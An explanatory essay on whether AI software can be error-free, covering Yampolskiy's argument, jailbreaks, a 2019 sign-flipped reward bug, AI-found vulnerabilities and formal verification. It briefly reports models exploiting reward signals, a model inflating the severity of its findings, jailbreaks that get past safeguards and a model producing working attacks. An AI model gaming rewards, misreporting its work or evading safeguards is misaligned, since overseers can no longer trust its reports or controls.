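# Can large AI software be made free of errors, and what do jailbreaks and unintended uses show about AI risk?

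## What is claimed when people say that AI software will always contain errors?

Large computer programs contain mistakes, and some AI researchers conclude from this that nobody can make a very advanced AI system safe. A mistake in a word processor can waste a user's afternoon, but a mistake in a system powerful enough to endanger everyone might leave nobody to fix it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety and cybersecurity, has argued along these lines for about ten years, and he summarized the argument in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

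In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman began by asking how likely it was that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that outperforms all humans in all domains, would destroy human civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy answered that controlling such a system would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he thought as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He said developers might do a good job with the next few models, but the systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and some people will want to misuse them. He added that someone whose account is hacked can change the password and order a new credit card, but humanity can't recover from extinction. In his view, Fridman was therefore asking about the chances of creating "the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs" and keeping it free of bugs for a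 hundred years.

Fridman asked whether keeping the less capable systems that would come first safe counted for anything. Yampolskiy replied that nobody had yet made any system safe at its own level of capability. He thought that people had probably managed to make every large language model (the kind of AI system, trained on vast amounts of text, that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT) "do something developers didn't intend it to do". Fridman objected that going from an unintended output to the death of millions or billions of people was "a big leap", and Yampolskiy agreed. He said that today's systems do limited damage when they fail because they are capable of only limited damage, but that with a system able to affect all of humanity "the damage is proportionate".

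Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Complex software always contains bugs.
2. An advanced AI system is complex software, more complex than any before it.
3. The models already in use bear this out, since people have got every one of them to do things its developers did not intend.
4. A single failure of a superintelligence could be final.
5. Therefore nobody can make a superintelligence safe.

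*Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs the arguments of podcast guests on AI risk, finds eight premises behind Yampolskiy's conclusion. It marks one as implicit, that nobody has ever created a complex software system and kept it free of bugs indefinitely, though much later in the interview Yampolskiy repeats with approval Fridman's remark that there is always a bug. The reconstruction also includes a premise missing from the five steps above, that guaranteeing permanent safety is equivalent to having zero bugs. The conclusion needs this premise because if some bugs are harmless, or if something outside the software can contain the harmful ones, steps 1 to 4 could all be true and step 5 false. Yampolskiy introduces the equivalence as a rewording of Fridman's question and gives no separate argument for it at that point.

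The comparison with perpetual motion is also stronger than its premises justify. Physics forbids a perpetual motion machine, but Yampolskiy's claim here that complex software always has bugs is a generalisation from experience. Elsewhere in the interview, he also appeals to formal impossibility results.

An older written version of the claim is about attacks. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) says that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to make sure that no attack gets past the safety mechanisms. The paper calls that standard unachievable because, it argues, every security system eventually fails. It applies the standard only to general AI. It rates failures of narrow systems, which do one kind of task, as moderately serious, the same as ordinary security failures.

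Yampolskiy still makes this argument just as firmly. On 1 September 2026 he told Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, that people were trying to build a machine that would never make a mistake, however much it improved itself and whoever hacked it. "I don't think that's a property of complex software systems," he said. He said some colleagues reply that this is obvious because no software is safe, while others reply that AI will help make AI safe when the time comes. He also said that the figure of more than 99 per cent that journalists and podcasters attribute to him is not the result of a calculation. It expresses his belief that control is impossible, much as someone might put the odds of building a perpetual motion machine at zero. He proposes building narrow tools, such as programs that predict how proteins fold, and never building a general superintelligence.

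### Bugs, specifications and jailbreaks

Several words in this argument have technical meanings, though people often use them loosely. A *specification* is a statement, ideally in mathematical form, of what a system must and must not do. In the 2026 interview, Yampolskiy gives a flight-scheduling program as an example of software that is easy to test. Its specification might include the rule that no flight may leave after the date the traveller has to arrive. A *bug* is a fault that makes a program behave differently from what its specification or designer requires, such as a line of code that compares the two dates the wrong way round. A *vulnerability* is a bug that an attacker can use to break the system's security, perhaps to read other travellers' passport numbers.

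Programmers look for bugs mostly by testing, running the program on some inputs and checking the results. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification for every input the specification covers. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do this for small programs that always respond to the same input in the same way. He told Fridman that nobody knows how to do it for software that keeps learning and rewriting its own code.

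Proving a chatbot free of errors is difficult from the start because nobody has a complete specification for one. Its developers want it to be helpful and to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but they have not stated either goal precisely enough for a mathematical proof. Yampolskiy said in 2024 that he had seen nobody turn notions such as "good" or "desirable" into something a programmer could implement. Developers instead use *safeguards*, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. They train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts. Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026) reported that Yampolskiy, at a conference in Seoul in September 2026, dismissed many of these safeguards as "after-the-fact filtering" that falls short of control over the system itself.

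A *jailbreak* is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. It usually requires no coding error. The computer carries out every instruction as the programmers wrote it, and the model still gives the forbidden answer. For this reason, a jailbreak only partly resembles an attack on a vulnerability, although people who work in security tend to think of it as one.

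### Code and weights

That is possible because an AI system has two layers. One is code that people write, including the programs that train and run the model. The other is the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what a neural network does. Programmers do not choose these numbers. The training program starts with arbitrary values, gives the network an example, compares its output with the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Yampolskiy told Hagens that the resulting network is essentially a large matrix of numbers. A researcher may find that one cell in it responds to faces and still have little idea how the whole network makes a decision.

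Faults in ordinary code and faults in a model's weights need different kinds of repair. When ordinary code gives a wrong result, a programmer can trace it to the line responsible, change that line, and explain why the fault will not return. A fault in the weights has no such line, because the behaviour comes from many numbers acting together. No specification states what any one of them should be, so none is wrong by itself. Developers can train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, or put a filter around it, and then test again. If the bad behaviour has stopped, they know only that it has stopped for the inputs they tried. Yampolskiy told Fridman, "We can only rule out bugs we find."

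A fault in the code can still end up in the weights, as happened in an accident at OpenAI in 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to train GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million weights, to continue passages of fiction in a positive, happy tone. Paid labellers read four possible continuations at a time and picked the best. The team used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which texts people would prefer. The training program then adjusted GPT-2's weights so that its continuations earned higher scores from the reward model.

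Left to itself, this procedure finds nonsense that happens to score well. In a trial run with an automatic scorer and no restraint, the output degenerated into strings like "easily easily easily". The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from ordinary English, and trained GPT-2 on this combined reward:

$$R = r - \beta\,(\log \pi - \log \rho)$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training gives it after the opening passage, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The difference between the logarithms of π and ρ grows when the model in training is likely to produce text that the original model would hardly ever have produced. The number β sets how heavily this difference counts.

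Then somebody reorganised the code, and the change introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole formula would have turned the penalty into a bonus for strange text, and the model would have produced gibberish, which anyone would have noticed at a glance. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues describe this in words and not in code; the outcome they report fits a reading on which the two reversals of the penalty cancelled out, so that the program was in effect training on

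$$R' = -r - \beta\,(\log \pi - \log \rho)$$

Training still pushed the model towards fluent English, but the preferences were reversed. The written instructions had told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it, however cheerful it was, so the reversed preferences ranked it highest. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, no matter how innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They later suggested giving labellers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker on an assembly line stop production.

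This was an ordinary bug, and the programmers could correct it once they knew of it. But correcting the code does not change a model already trained with it. The reversed preferences were encoded in hundreds of millions of weights, and the way to remove them was to train again from the original model.

The same experiments also produced a fault that correcting the code would not have fixed. Ziegler and colleagues trained other versions of GPT-2 to summarise texts, and the models with the most feedback copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Labellers preferred these copies to summaries written by people in 96 and 84 per cent of comparisons respectively. Their instructions told them to mark down inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a labeller in a hurry can check for copied sentences very fast. The researchers thought the human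 summaries captured the texts better, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The code was correct and the training worked, but the preferences it used were not quite the ones the team had in mind. One can even dispute whether copying was a fault, since it kept the summaries true (29 out of 30 for news articles, when the researchers checked) and nobody had specified how much copying was too much.

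### Three claims that people run together

"AI software will always contain errors" can mean that the code has bugs, that the model misbehaves, or that the system is dangerous. Yampolskiy switches between these meanings in his argument without saying so, as do many who have replied to it.

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) distinguishes errors from failures, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A failure is an event in which a system does not do what it should, and an error is a static condition that may lead to one. A bug is an error in what programmers wrote, and it can lie in a program for decades without causing a failure if the input that would trigger it never arrives. Yampolskiy demanded zero bugs in 2024 and zero slips in 2026. These demands differ, because a program full of bugs may never slip if none of them is triggered, and a program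 that follows its specification perfectly may still do harm if the specification was bad.

A model misbehaves when its outputs differ from what its developers wanted. Jailbreaks and the copied summaries are misbehavior in this sense, and they show almost nothing about the quality of the code. Even if a team proved every line of its training program correct, people could still be able to jailbreak the resulting model.

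Danger depends not only on the model but also on what the system has access to, who is using it, and whether a person or a safeguard intercepts a bad output before it takes effect. OpenAI's reversed sign was a real bug that made a model misbehave about as thoroughly as a model can, yet the accident the researchers described was a spoiled training run. A program with no bug and no misbehavior may be very dangerous if it does exactly what a malicious owner specified.

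Fridman's "big leap" is from a model that misbehaves to a system that is dangerous on the scale of a civilisation. Yampolskiy answers that damage grows with capability. That addresses how bad a failure would be if a superintelligence misbehaved and nothing stopped it, but not how often more capable models will misbehave, or whether smaller accidents will give people enough warning to build defences, as Fridman expected they would.

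## How many errors does large conventional software contain, and can they all be found?

Yampolskiy's first premise, that complex software always contains bugs, applies to programs of every kind. Most of the evidence for it comes from conventional software, in which people wrote the instructions line by line. For decades that evidence was limited to the bugs experts had time to find. In 2026 AI models became good enough at reading code to search much faster, and they found hundreds of flaws in programs that specialists had been checking for many years. These results give a rough idea of how many flaws the experts had missed, but not of how many remain.

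### Firefox and curl

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, used to rely heavily on *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing reaches some parts of the code better than others, and only a few experts could find the remaining bugs by reading the source. Early in 2026, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 try reading the source for bugs. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as highly severe, equal to almost a fifth of the number of such flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. The model scanned nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, so about four in five reports did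 not turn out to be security bugs.

Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found in this search, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. (A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers.) The official security advisory for the release has only 41 entries. The Next Web explains that 271 is the number of separate defects in the code, while some advisory entries group many defects together.

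Mozilla predicted that defenders would be able to find every bug, writing that "the defects are finite." It argued that attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one bug and could search for months, while defenders had to find them all. If a machine can cheaply find every bug that a human expert can, defenders can find them before attackers do. Mozilla's engineers had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. They also do not expect AI to uncover kinds of flaw beyond human understanding, because people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about whether it was correct.

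The number of defects in any one version of Firefox is surely finite, because the code is finite. The Firefox figures alone do not show that people can find them all, which is a much stronger claim. When one search finds twelve times as many bugs as the previous one, the earlier search must have missed many, and the later one may have too.

The search went differently at curl, a program for transferring data over the internet. It has more than twenty billion installations, in devices such as phones, cars and televisions, but at 176,000 lines of code it is far smaller than a browser. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report from someone who had run Mythos on the code. It listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that his security team spent some hours on the list and accepted one, of low severity.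 Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and one was a bug that didn't affect security. The report described about twenty bugs in all, with few false alarms among them.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. But other AI tools had already examined curl. Over the previous eight to ten months, they had led to 200 to 300 fixes, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities, and he points out that those tools had the easier bugs to find. Over its history, curl has had 188 published vulnerabilities, or about one for every 940 lines of its present code, although the program never contained all 188 at once and its developers have written the average line about four times.

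Stenberg did not think the search was finished, and new reports arrived while he was drafting his post. By early November Anthropic had sent the project 45 reports. Stenberg had analysed 34 of them and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). So Yampolskiy's premise holds even for a small program whose developers have taken unusual care, but the remaining errors seem much less serious than those Mozilla found in Firefox.

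### Project Glasswing and the 100,000 vulnerabilities

Both searches were part of Anthropic's wider effort to find flaws before attackers have similar tools. Since April 2026, its Project Glasswing has given selected organisations access to Mythos to check their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. An editorial in the Times Leader puts the project's total for April to July at more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, without a breakdown.

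Anthropic has also searched open-source programs, whose code anyone may read. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate findings in its running tally. External security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 (94.2 per cent) as valid. The programs' maintainers, many of them volunteers, had received 5,087 reports and patched 629. Of those reports, 3,225 came straight from Anthropic and may include false alarms. In late May, Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that 1,596 findings had been reported and 97 patched.

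If 94.2 per cent of all candidates were valid, Anthropic would have found about 35,800 real flaws. But nobody has shown that the reviewed candidates are typical of the rest, and Stenberg rejected more than half of the reports he analysed.

The model also tends to overrate the severity of its findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent of the same flaws. In an earlier check, security firms assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical and agreed that 62.4 per cent belonged in those classes, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*.

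Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, and he has repeatedly found inconsistencies between Anthropic's records. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed, against the 629 on its dashboard. The security expert Bruce Schneier was also suspicious of the project's first status report, complaining in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures without releasing the details.

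The broadest count comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public catalogue that gives each reported vulnerability a number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 on 13 November. Another tally cited there had reached 97,664 by the next morning, more than double the 48,150 it recorded for all of 2025. The increase surprised specialists. In June FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, had raised its forecast for the year to only about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

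These figures count reported flaws, and reporting practices have changed. According to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock, more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, and some have added old flaws that were missing from the catalogue. The team behind Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, has issued its own numbers since 2024. *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (Jericho, 2026) reports that the team knowingly includes bugs that may not be vulnerabilities, because "any bug could be a security bug". To reduce this noise, the research group Epoch AI counted only high- or critical-severity flaws reported by 21 notable organisations. It still found more than 3.5 times as many in June as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos, so changes in how flaws are recorded are unlikely to explain the whole rise. Epoch adds that some of the rise may come from greater interest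 in looking for bugs.

It is also hard to say how many of the flaws AI found. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI, but NDTV (2026) reported that his company counted only 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year. The company traces only 442 of the year's entries to Anthropic. The credited count is probably too low, because people who find a bug with an AI tool need not mention the tool. Google's staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one July update of its Chrome browser, and Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) says that technology firms are finding many such flaws with in-house AI.

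Attackers are known to have used very few of these flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that it has confirmed hackers exploited. By NDTV's count, CISA had added 283 in 2026 when the catalogue stood at more than 84,000, or about three for every thousand, compared with 245 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's more inclusive list gained 1,363, about 1.4 per cent of the flaws published, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Both proportions are rough, since evidence of an attack may surface months later and changes in reporting inflate the count of published flaws. But the number of published flaws doubled, while CISA's list grew only a little faster than the year before.

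### Estimating the bugs that nobody has found

Researchers can estimate how many bugs remain from how quickly they stop finding new ones. The method comes from biologists who count wild animals, and the security researcher Dan Geer applied it to software about ten years ago, as Aggarwal and Singh explain in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*.

Suppose that a program contains *N* bugs and that a search finds a fraction *p* of whatever bugs are present. The first search catches *c*₁ = *pN*. The developers fix those bugs, and a second search with the same effort catches the same fraction of the remainder, so that *c*₂ = *p*(*N* − *c*₁). Dividing the second catch by the first gives 1 − *p*, which means that *p* = (*c*₁ − *c*₂)/*c*₁. Since *N* = *c*₁/*p*, the original total is

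$$N = \frac{c_1^2}{c_1 - c_2}$$

If the first search finds 100 bugs and the second finds 60, the estimated total is 100 squared divided by the drop of 40, or 250. By this estimate, each search found 40 per cent of the bugs present at the time, and 90 remain. If the second search had found 95, the estimate would have been 2,000, because a small drop between searches suggests that the total is very large.

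The calculation assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find, which they are not. Suppose a program has 100 obvious bugs, each with a 90 per cent chance of being found in a search, and 900 obscure ones, each with a 1 per cent chance. The first search would find about 99 bugs and the second about 18 more. The formula would then put the original total at 121 instead of 1,000, because the searches would have found nearly all the obvious bugs but only about 2 per cent of the obscure ones. Someone who knew only how many bugs each search found would think that few were left.

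The estimate is even less reliable when the second search uses a stronger tool, because that tool finds bugs that the earlier one had almost no chance of finding. In Firefox, the first search found 22 bugs and the second found 271, which the formula turns into a total of about minus two. The formula should not be applied to these searches, because they differed in effort and method, but the negative total shows how little the first search could have revealed about the second. Two equal passes with Opus alone would have produced an estimate of only the bugs that Opus could find.

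A team at Arizona State University had a similar result with the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The team found about 300 flaws with older GPT models, according to WeLiveSecurity (2026). The number rose to about 600 after the team organised the models' work in the way Mythos does, and to about 1,000 after it trained them on the properties of known vulnerabilities. Each improvement in the tool revealed more bugs that were already in the kernel.

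Aggarwal and Singh, who work for a company that runs bug-hunting programmes, conclude that vulnerabilities are dense, meaning so numerous that fixing them one at a time achieves little. Their calculation uses invented catches of 800 and 720 to reach a total of 8,000, so it illustrates the idea without testing it. The curl results suggest the opposite for at least one well-maintained program. The method can never show that no bugs are left, because a search that finds nothing shows only that this tool can find no more. A mathematical proof, where one is possible, also covers bugs that nobody has thought to look for.

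### Could the number reach zero?

At the end of April 2026, a few days before the Mythos report reached him, Stenberg asked in *Approaching zero bugs?* whether a project could reach a point where it has no bugs left and catches any new one almost at once. He writes that the answer depends partly on how much the tools will improve, which he leaves open. But he also points out that developers keep adding features, which bring new bugs, and that every fix may introduce a bug of its own. Some of the fixes that AI tools suggest are incomplete or wrong.

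If developers add 20 bugs a month and their tools find and fix a quarter of all the bugs present each month, the number of bugs settles at 80. At that point the tools fix 20 bugs a month, as many as developers add. With better tools that fix half the bugs each month, the number settles at 40. It reaches zero only if developers stop adding bugs or the tools catch every one immediately.

Stenberg suggests watching the age of reported bugs. If tools find nearly everything, the old bugs will soon be gone and new reports will concern only recent code. In the calculation above, a bug survives for four months on average with the first set of tools and two months with the better set. Age is a more useful sign than the number of reports, because that number can also fall when fewer people are looking. By this measure the 2026 bug hunt was far from over, since many of the flaws it uncovered had gone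 unnoticed for years, as the Times Leader noted.

There are still grounds for optimism. Developers can run the same tools on new code before releasing it, which reduces both the number of bugs released and how long they survive. WeLiveSecurity describes a possible peak in discoveries followed by almost flawless software, but concedes that this may be wishful thinking. According to a news report listed in *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), Linux creator Linus Torvalds saw signs in early November that the flood of AI-prompted patches had already peaked. However, Help Net Security warns that a dip in published vulnerabilities often means only that the people who process them are ill or on holiday.

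AI also writes more and more of the code. Mozilla's forecast depends on people being able to understand how Firefox is built. In a footnote, Mozilla acknowledges that programs developed with AI may become too complex for people to understand, and that their bugs may grow more complex as fast as the tools improve, or faster. Help Net Security adds that AI assistants now produce throwaway programs on demand, whose flaws never reach any public catalogue. Something close to Mozilla's hope is plausible for a well-designed program that changes slowly, but much less plausible for software as a whole.

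### Fixes that cause failures

The rush to fix bugs may itself have caused outages. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). Hendrix and Faler cited news reports of these outages as a sign that hurried patching was causing failures, and experts quoted in HeadTopics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say* suspected the same.

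The official explanations support this only in part:

| Organisation | Official explanation |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer |
| FAA | A flood of data from two sites on its telecommunications network |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in a hardware system on its own premises |
| Apple | An internal update |
| NSA | Patches for a recently discovered flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use |

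Officials have directly tied only one of these outages, the NSA's, to the bug hunt. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after the PHP patches, but the agency cited scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft denied that AI had caused its outage but did not say what the summer fix was for. The FAA's trouble began with a new router that a contractor had installed in Arkansas, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. None of the organisations blamed hackers. NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* traces the four outages other than the NSA's to routine changes inside complex systems.

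The outages are therefore weak evidence that the search for vulnerabilities is making software less reliable, but better evidence for Stenberg's more modest point that any change, even a fix, can introduce a fault. Microsoft introduced its defect in a fix, and the defect went unnoticed for months until a later network change and a shortage of server capacity exposed it.

### Many bugs, few failures

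That delay is typical of bugs, so the number of bugs in a program is a poor guide to how often the program fails. The classic evidence is a 1984 study by Edward Adams of IBM, *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, which used customers' failure reports for several large IBM products to estimate how often each underlying fault would cause trouble. Most did so extremely rarely. About a third would each cause a failure at a single installation only once in around 5,000 years, on average. A small minority of faults caused most of the failures that customers met often.

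A thousand faults that each cause a failure about once every 5,000 years would together make one installation fail about once every five years. A single fault triggered every week would cause failures about 260 times as often. The owner would hardly notice if someone removed 900 of the thousand rare faults. Adams asked whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet troubled them. For faults this rare, the benefit was tiny, and a customer could be better off without the fix if it had even a small chance of introducing a fault that caused failures more often.

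The number of installations also matters. IBM could learn of such rare faults only because many customers ran the same software. If curl had a fault that struck each installation once every 5,000 years, its twenty billion installations would produce about four million failures a year. So a failure rate that is negligible for one user may be unacceptable for a system on which everyone depends. When a single failure would be a catastrophe, the rate has to be so low that ordinary testing cannot confirm it.

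Adams's figures describe customers who come across faults by accident. An attacker searches for the rare input deliberately and can then use it every day. The rate of exploitation in 2026 was also low partly because turning a bug into an attack takes work, and that work is getting easier. Aggarwal and Singh report that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs embedded in web pages, into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working attacks from the same flaws. The rarity of a fault offers little protection against an attacker that can search this well, so Yampolskiy's demand for zero bugs is more reasonable against such an attacker than against accidents.

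## What does a mathematical proof that a program is correct guarantee?

A proof shows that a program meets its specification for every input, unlike a search for bugs, but it holds only under certain assumptions. If the specification leaves something out or an assumption is false, even a one-line program with a flawless proof can still do the wrong thing.

### The larger of two numbers

Take a program that receives two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and should return the larger. The code is: if *a* ≥ *b*, return *a*; otherwise return *b*. The first step is to write down what the result *r* must satisfy. An obvious attempt is

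$$r \ge a \quad \text{and} \quad r \ge b$$

The program meets this specification. But so does a program that ignores any minus signs and adds the two numbers together, which returns 8 when given 3 and 5. A proof that this second program is "correct" would contain no mistake, because the specification never requires the result to be one of the two inputs. The full version adds that condition:

$$r \ge a \quad \text{and} \quad r \ge b \quad \text{and} \quad (r = a \ \text{or} \ r = b)$$

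The second step is to state the assumptions, which are that the inputs are whole numbers, the computer compares them correctly, and "if" and "return" mean what the programmer thinks they mean.

The third step is the proof, which has two cases. If *a* ≥ *b*, the program returns *a*. Then *r* = *a*, *r* ≥ *a* because every number is at least as large as itself, and *r* ≥ *b* because *a* ≥ *b* in this case. If *a* ≥ *b* is false, then *b* is larger than *a*, the program returns *b*, and the same reasoning works with the letters exchanged. Every possible pair falls into one of these two cases, so the proof covers them all. Testing could not, because there are too many pairs. Computers commonly store whole numbers in 64 binary digits, which allows 2¹²⁸ pairs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years.

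Now suppose the programmer had written the comparison as *a* − *b* ≥ 0. This is the same condition in ordinary arithmetic, where numbers have no upper limit, and the proof still works there. But a signed 64-bit number on a computer cannot exceed about 9.2 quintillion. If *a* is 9 quintillion and *b* is minus 1 quintillion, the difference is too large to store. Most processors wrap it round to a negative number, so the program returns *b* even though *a* is larger.

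Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a correctness proof generally shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified system can therefore disappoint its owner if φ is false or ψ is not what the owner wanted. Their example of a bad ψ is requiring a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, which it can do by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. They point out that nobody can prove that a specification is the right one, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with.

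### A kernel and a compiler

Two projects showed that such proofs are possible for programs people actually use. One is seL4, an operating-system kernel. Because a kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is deliberately small and leaves tasks such as controlling devices to ordinary programs.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) built the proof in *seL4* in layers. The top layer is an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do. The middle layer is a more detailed specification that includes all the data structures, and the bottom layer is the C code. The team proved that each layer does only what the layer above allows. The proof allows programs running on the kernel to do anything, so it covers malicious ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, no request from such a program can crash the kernel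 or send it into an endless loop.

Much of the work went into proving more than 150 *invariants*, statements that must remain true whatever the kernel does. One example is that each item in a list points back to the item before it. Invariants take a lot of work to prove because every part of the kernel has to preserve them, including parts unrelated to what the invariant describes.

The other project is CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into a processor's own instructions. A faulty compiler can put errors into a program whose source code has none. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a proof that any translation CompCert produces behaves in a way the source program allows. Leroy notes that a compiler that rejected every program would also count as verified under this definition. The guarantee also doesn't cover source programs that break the rules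 of C. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* gives the example of a program that writes to the third place in a list with only two places. The translated program may finish normally or jump to an arbitrary point in memory.

Klein and colleagues and Leroy reported these figures for the early versions:

| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language | About 5,900 lines defining the translation |
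| Proof | About 200,000 lines, including libraries | About 32,000 lines |
| Effort | 2.2 person-years for the kernel, about 20 for the proof and its tools | About 3 person-years in all |
| Taken on trust | Compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management, hardware | Parser, assembler and linker; the formal definitions of both languages; the tools that built the compiler; the proof software |

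Both proofs have since grown. seL4's proof files had reached about 500,000 lines by 2015, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, and AbsInt says CompCert's proof is 100,000 lines long and took six person-years.

*What the Proofs Assume* explains that on some processors, automatic tools now prove that the compiled seL4 kernel matches its C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They must also make sure that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes. Any software, even if proved correct, can also fail if a cosmic ray changes a value in memory.

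Even with these gaps, the proof exposed errors that testing had missed. Testing and student projects had uncovered 16 defects in seL4's C code before the main verification began, and the verification uncovered another 144, or about one defect per 54 lines in total. Most of the 144 were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification or changes that someone had forgotten to carry through, and many could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

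### Where verified software fails

Soon after CompCert's release, Yang, Chen and colleagues put it through a hard independent test, described in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They wrote Csmith, a program that generates random but valid C programs. They translated each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and the majority suggested which. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

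At first, Csmith found errors in CompCert too. Six were mistranslations in its front end, the unverified part that prepares source code for the rest of the compiler. Csmith's test programs also led CompCert to generate instructions containing a number too large for the 16 binary digits available. The proof had not ruled this out because CompCert's formal description of the processor omitted the size limit. That omission was the same kind of mistake as forgetting to require that a program for finding the larger of two numbers return one of the two. CompCert's developers had relied on the assembler, the next program in the chain, to catch such oversized numbers, and it did.

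In the middle stage of the compiler, which rewrites code to make it run faster, Csmith found 49 bugs in GCC and 75 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers, but none in CompCert, whose middle stage is verified. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Csmith could find no mistranslation in the development version, although Yang and colleagues had devoted about six years of processor time to the search. The test was incomplete because Csmith did not generate programs that used text strings or fractional numbers. Errors kept appearing in the part without a proof, and CompCert's release notes for July 2023 mention fixes for minor issues there.

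Software that has been proved correct can still have serious bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified *distributed systems*, in which several computers cooperate over a network. Reading and testing the code revealed 16 bugs, many with serious effects such as crashing a server. MIT's lecture notes on the paper, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, trace the problems to the places where verified code meets unverified code, such as the operating system that sends its messages. Some specifications guaranteed too little or too much, and the developers also relied on verification tools that nobody had verified.

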